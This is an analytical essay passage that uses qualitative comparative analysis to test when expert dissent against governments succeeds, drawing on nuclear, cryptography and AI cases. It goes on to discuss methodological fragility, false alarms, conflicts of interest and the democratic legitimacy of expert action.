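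A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, as nobody develops AIDS without HIV. It is sufficient if the outcome always follows. Two fractions measure how close a condition comes to being necessary:

consistency = successes with the condition ÷ all successes

coverage = successes with the condition ÷ all cases with the condition

Rubinson and Ragin call a condition "almost always necessary" if its consistency is above 0.9. Coverage shows how often the condition is present without success.

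| Condition | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Own act | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| No law | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| No race | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Strong ally | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Hard to undo | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Scarce | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

Only the first condition separates the successes from the failures. Every successful group could publish, campaign, release something or refuse work on its own authority, and the three groups that had to go through official channels all failed. This is a weaker version of Burja and Lerangis's rule that only the decision-maker has reliable influence, since the successful experts controlled their own actions but not the final decision. This control wasn't enough by itself. The critics of the Data Encryption Standard were free to object, and the government ignored them.

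QCA then identifies combinations of conditions that are sufficient for success. It compares two successful rows that differ in only one condition and drops that condition, because the experts succeeded both with and without it. The first two rows of the table differ only in whether the experts had a strong ally, so an ally made no difference when the other conditions were the same as in those rows.

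Six yes-or-no conditions give 64 possible combinations, and the ten cases cover only eight of them. Ragin shows why this matters with an example about welfare states. Six countries have strong unions, strong left-wing parties and generous welfare. Eight have strong unions without strong left-wing parties, five have neither, and none of these 13 has generous welfare. No country has strong left-wing parties and weak unions, so nobody can tell whether strong left-wing parties are enough to produce generous welfare or whether strong unions are needed too.

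A researcher can fill some of the empty rows by assumption. Suppose that none of the six conditions ever hurts the experts. The critics of missile defence succeeded with only their own act and a strong ally, so experts with both of these and some further advantage should succeed as well. This reasoning turns 14 of the 56 empty rows into successes and gives a short formula, in which × means "and" and + means "or":

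success = own act × [strong ally + no law × no race × (hard to undo + scarce)]

Experts who can act on their own succeed if they have a strong ally. Without one, they succeed only in peacetime and only where the law has a gap, and they must also either take a step that nobody can reverse or have skills that the other side can't replace.

### How fragile the result is

Four of the six successes had a strong ally. The other two routes in the formula depend on one case each, PGP and Google.

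With so few cases, a consistent table proves little. If coin tosses had filled in all six conditions and the outcome, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance that no two cases with identical conditions had different outcomes. Some methodologists have therefore proposed a minimum number of cases for each condition. In *A Phantom Menace*, Mkrtchyan and Thiem reject these benchmarks. They argue that random data can exactly duplicate the data from any real causal process, so no such test could distinguish the two. They may be right, but a researcher who has only the data still can't tell whether a pattern arose by chance.

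In 1997 the sociologist John Goldthorpe warned that misclassifying one case on a yes-or-no measure could change the whole result (quoted by Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*). The political scientist Simon Hug tested this in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013) by deleting or miscoding each of 16 countries in turn, and then every pair. He concluded that exploratory use of the method can be dramatically misleading if researchers ignore such errors. In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (2014), Krogslund, Choi and Poertner found similar problems when they repeated three published studies with slightly different settings.

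The ten cases do badly on the same kind of test, because reversing the outcome of any one of eight of them changes the formula. The exceptions are the Chicago scientists and the hydrogen bomb advisers, who share a row, so reversing one still leaves the other as a failure.

Two of these outcomes are open to serious dispute:

- **PGP.** Zimmermann's program spread and prosecutors dropped his case, but officials who worked on encryption policy barely noticed it. If success requires a change in policy, PGP failed. The formula then loses "hard to undo", because no other success depends on it.
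- **Google.** The staff changed what their employer did, but the military got the same work from other contractors. If success means changing how the military uses AI, they failed, and the formula loses "scarce".

With both changes, a strong ally alone separates success from failure. All four groups with a strong ally succeeded, and all six without one failed. Two defensible changes to one column therefore reduce the formula from several routes to success to a single condition.

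That rule has its own weakness, because it is easy to call an ally strong after it has won. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but they lost. If they had won, people would see a majority of the commission as a very strong ally.

A better check is to compare how different people responded to the same experts making the same argument. Issues in Science and Technology describes such a case. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in Berkeley, California, tried out an improved polygraph on a real crime, and newspapers named it the lie detector. Scientists repeatedly objected that it was unreliable. American judges, who worried that juries would be too impressed by it, mostly kept the results out of court. Employers liked the machine and ignored the objections. By 1983 employers and others outside the federal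 government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen people for jobs. Congress banned most of this screening in 1988. The scientists' evidence was much the same throughout, but it had an effect only where someone with the power to exclude the test wanted to do so.

The formula also fits Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department in 2026. The company could refuse on its own authority, but the department soon found other suppliers. The formula fits leaded petrol less well, because the US Public Health Service had no power to ban it in 1925, and this helped the manufacturer. A missing legal power helps experts who are resisting a government, but experts who want a government to restrain a company need it to have that power.

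### What the ten cases leave out

Four of the ten cases are about nuclear weapons and four are about cryptography. Hatz reviews many nuclear comparisons, which shows that other researchers also favour famous cases. Famous disputes left memoirs, lawsuits and declassified files, while many ordinary ones left no record.

Quiet successes are especially easy to miss. When an engineer persuades a manager to delay a launch, the only trace may be a changed schedule, whereas the *Challenger* disaster led to a presidential commission. Suppose engineers give 100 serious warnings and managers heed 60 of them. If historians learn of one in 20 of the heeded warnings and half of the ignored ones, they will find 3 successes and 20 failures. The recorded success rate would be 13 per cent, although the true rate was 60 per cent. This gap in the record may partly explain why all three groups that relied on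 official channels appear to have failed. Private advice could work much better than the table suggests.

The cases also influenced one another, so they are not ten separate tests. Diffie's work or arguments played a part in all four cryptography cases, which may be closer to one long dispute. A success in one case can also make a later one harder. Stanford Magazine reports that the NSA's failed bill to restrict cryptographic research was modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which came out of the atomic scientists' own campaign for civilian control. The magazine also describes the agency relying on research grants and technical standards once it saw that it could not win a public argument about censorship.

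### The problem of credit

Experts are more likely to succeed with a strong ally, but the ally makes it harder to tell what the experts contributed. Dahl's test requires estimating how likely the same outcome would have been without the experts, and the table has no case in which the software industry fought key escrow without cryptographers.

Most of the witnesses in Jarvis and Martin's study credited industry, but Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins" and that privacy groups are far less formidable without industry. He did not say how the companies would have done alone. Jim Dempsey, who worked for a digital rights group at the time, thought the cryptographers' 1997 report on key recovery had stopped officials from saying that they knew what they were doing and should be trusted. A company with an obvious commercial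 motive could not easily have done that.

The cryptographers seem to have played a modest but real role. The industry had the money and access, and they made its argument respectable. The campaign for civilian control of atomic energy is stronger evidence that experts can have influence, because scientists raised the alarm about the atomic energy bill before their allies had taken much interest in it.

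### How often experts raise false alarms

Experts can succeed and still be wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which regulators had acted on a health or environmental danger that turned out not to exist. They collected 88 alleged examples from books, articles, websites and interviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the risk was not there.

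Only four of the 88 qualified:

- the American response to swine flu in 1976, which itself caused some deaths
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no government had acted on, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

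The result depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. Louis Anthony Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for calling highly uncertain risks "real". Cox argued that this version sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30, over a third of the list.

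A few authors, most of them critics of regulation, supplied most of the 88 examples. The cases are therefore a sample of complaints about regulation, and four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. To find that rate, someone would have to check every warning that led to a rule and count how many were mistaken.

The definition also excludes false alarms that did harm even though no regulator acted on them. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. No government restricted the vaccine, so the review counts the case as an unregulated alarm. But many parents refused the vaccine, and measles returned. Hansen and Tickner make a good case that critics exaggerate how often regulators overreact, but they give much less reason to think that experts who go straight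 to the public are usually right.

### Hellman's motives and the two Bakers

The cryptographers' success is harder to judge than a false alarm, because it helped some people and harmed others. Martin Hellman, who came to regret having followed his ego, told Stanford Magazine that "it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons". He objected to the way he had made the decision, which would have led him to publish even then.

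Hellman's written arguments from 1977 were better than his motives. In a memorandum to Stanford's lawyer, he conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption and that computers might one day make police-state surveillance possible. A reader can judge those claims without knowing what Hellman wanted for himself. His motives matter more when looking for facts he might have overlooked because he didn't want to find them.

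Stewart Baker thought the NSA's fears were already coming true in the 1990s. He described a child pornographer in Santa Clara, California, whose encrypted diaries had hindered the police, according to Elon University's *The use of non-escrowed encryption would create a society*, an entry in a collection of early internet predictions. Baker warned in 1995 that encryption without escrow would produce a society that "protects pedophiles and criminals". Investigators have since encountered many more locked phones and unreadable messages, so he was right that some criminals would benefit.

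To show that this harm was too great, though, he would have to compare it with the crimes that encryption prevents. These are much harder to count, because a thief who fails to read a bank's messages doesn't appear in any police file. Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, came to a different view from Baker's. He told Stanford Magazine that if he could decide again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. The two men were partly talking about different things, since Inman was thinking of foreign intelligence and theft, and Baker of the police.

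Jim Baker was the FBI's general counsel when it tried to make Apple unlock a terrorist's iPhone, but he later changed his mind. Boing Boing (2019) reports that he criticised attempts to make companies send out altered software updates, arguing that people who feared such updates might stop installing them and so leave their devices open to criminals and foreign spies.

### Experts paid by weapons makers

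Money, like ego, can bias experts. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in his book *Strange Stability* that many American arms-control experts depended on the weapons business they claimed to restrain. According to Matias (2026), who summarises the book in an essay of the same title, these experts advised the government, called for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. Wilson calls the policy that suited them "development without deployment", under which researchers could keep designing weapons with public money as long as nobody put the weapons into service.

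Wilson's most surprising example is the *Scientific American* article by Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin against missile defence. He found that their original draft supported the system, and that the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Later scientists, unaware of this, saw them as models of the independent expert.

A contract doesn't make a technical argument wrong, and anyone with the right training could check whether cheap decoys would fool a missile defence. But members of Congress could not check the physics themselves and relied partly on the authors' independence, so they had a right to know about the contract.

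Wilson's account could also change the truth table. If Bethe and Garwin began as supporters of the system, it is doubtful whether their case belongs among those of experts who opposed their government. It is the only success that took place during a race. If it is removed, all the remaining successes came when officials saw no war or race under way, so "no race" becomes a necessary condition, as "own act" already is.

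Matias sees the same danger in AI, where scientists who warn about a technology may have undisclosed investments in it or consult for the companies that make it. Many of the AI company employees who asked for a slower pace in 2026 owned shares in their employers. That could bias them for or against a slowdown, which might protect their employers from new competitors or lower the value of the shares.

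### The democratic objection

Even experts who are honest and correct have no mandate. Voters didn't choose them, can't remove them, and may care about things the experts don't. At the 1976 hearing on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci said, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." He thought the people who would live with the results should help decide.

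Experts can also be wrong about matters just outside their own field. Waldman gives the example of sheep farming in Cumbria, in northern England, after rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The government banned the movement and slaughter of affected sheep. Its physicists expected the soil to lock up the caesium quickly, and the ban was supposed to last three weeks. Their evidence came from alkaline clay, but the Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soil, in which caesium keeps moving back into the grass. Farmers who knew the land warned that the scientists were spoiling their experiments by fencing in sheep that normally roamed. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

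Waldman concludes that governments should not give one kind of expert a privileged say over a problem that involves several kinds of knowledge. This applies even more strongly to experts who have leverage as well as an advisory role. A government can overrule a physicist who gives bad advice, but a group that can block a project may never have to listen to people with other relevant knowledge, such as farmers.

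The usual reply is that governments and companies also act without consent. Roosevelt confined atomic policy to a handful of men, and most members of Congress did not know they were funding the bomb. Britain's order to Apple was secret. Ethyl sold leaded petrol without asking the people who would breathe the exhaust. In such cases the public already has no say, and an expert who reveals what is happening may be the only person who can give it one.

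That is a good defence of disclosure, but it doesn't cover everything that experts do. The atomic scientists of 1945 and the critics of missile defence took their arguments to Congress, which could have rejected them. The treaty limiting missile defence could also be undone, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002, after voters had elected a president who opposed it. Engineers who refuse work leave the government free to hire someone else. Releasing a program like PGP is different because no one can recall it, even after an election. The release settles the question for people who had no part in the decision, including those who would have agreed with it.
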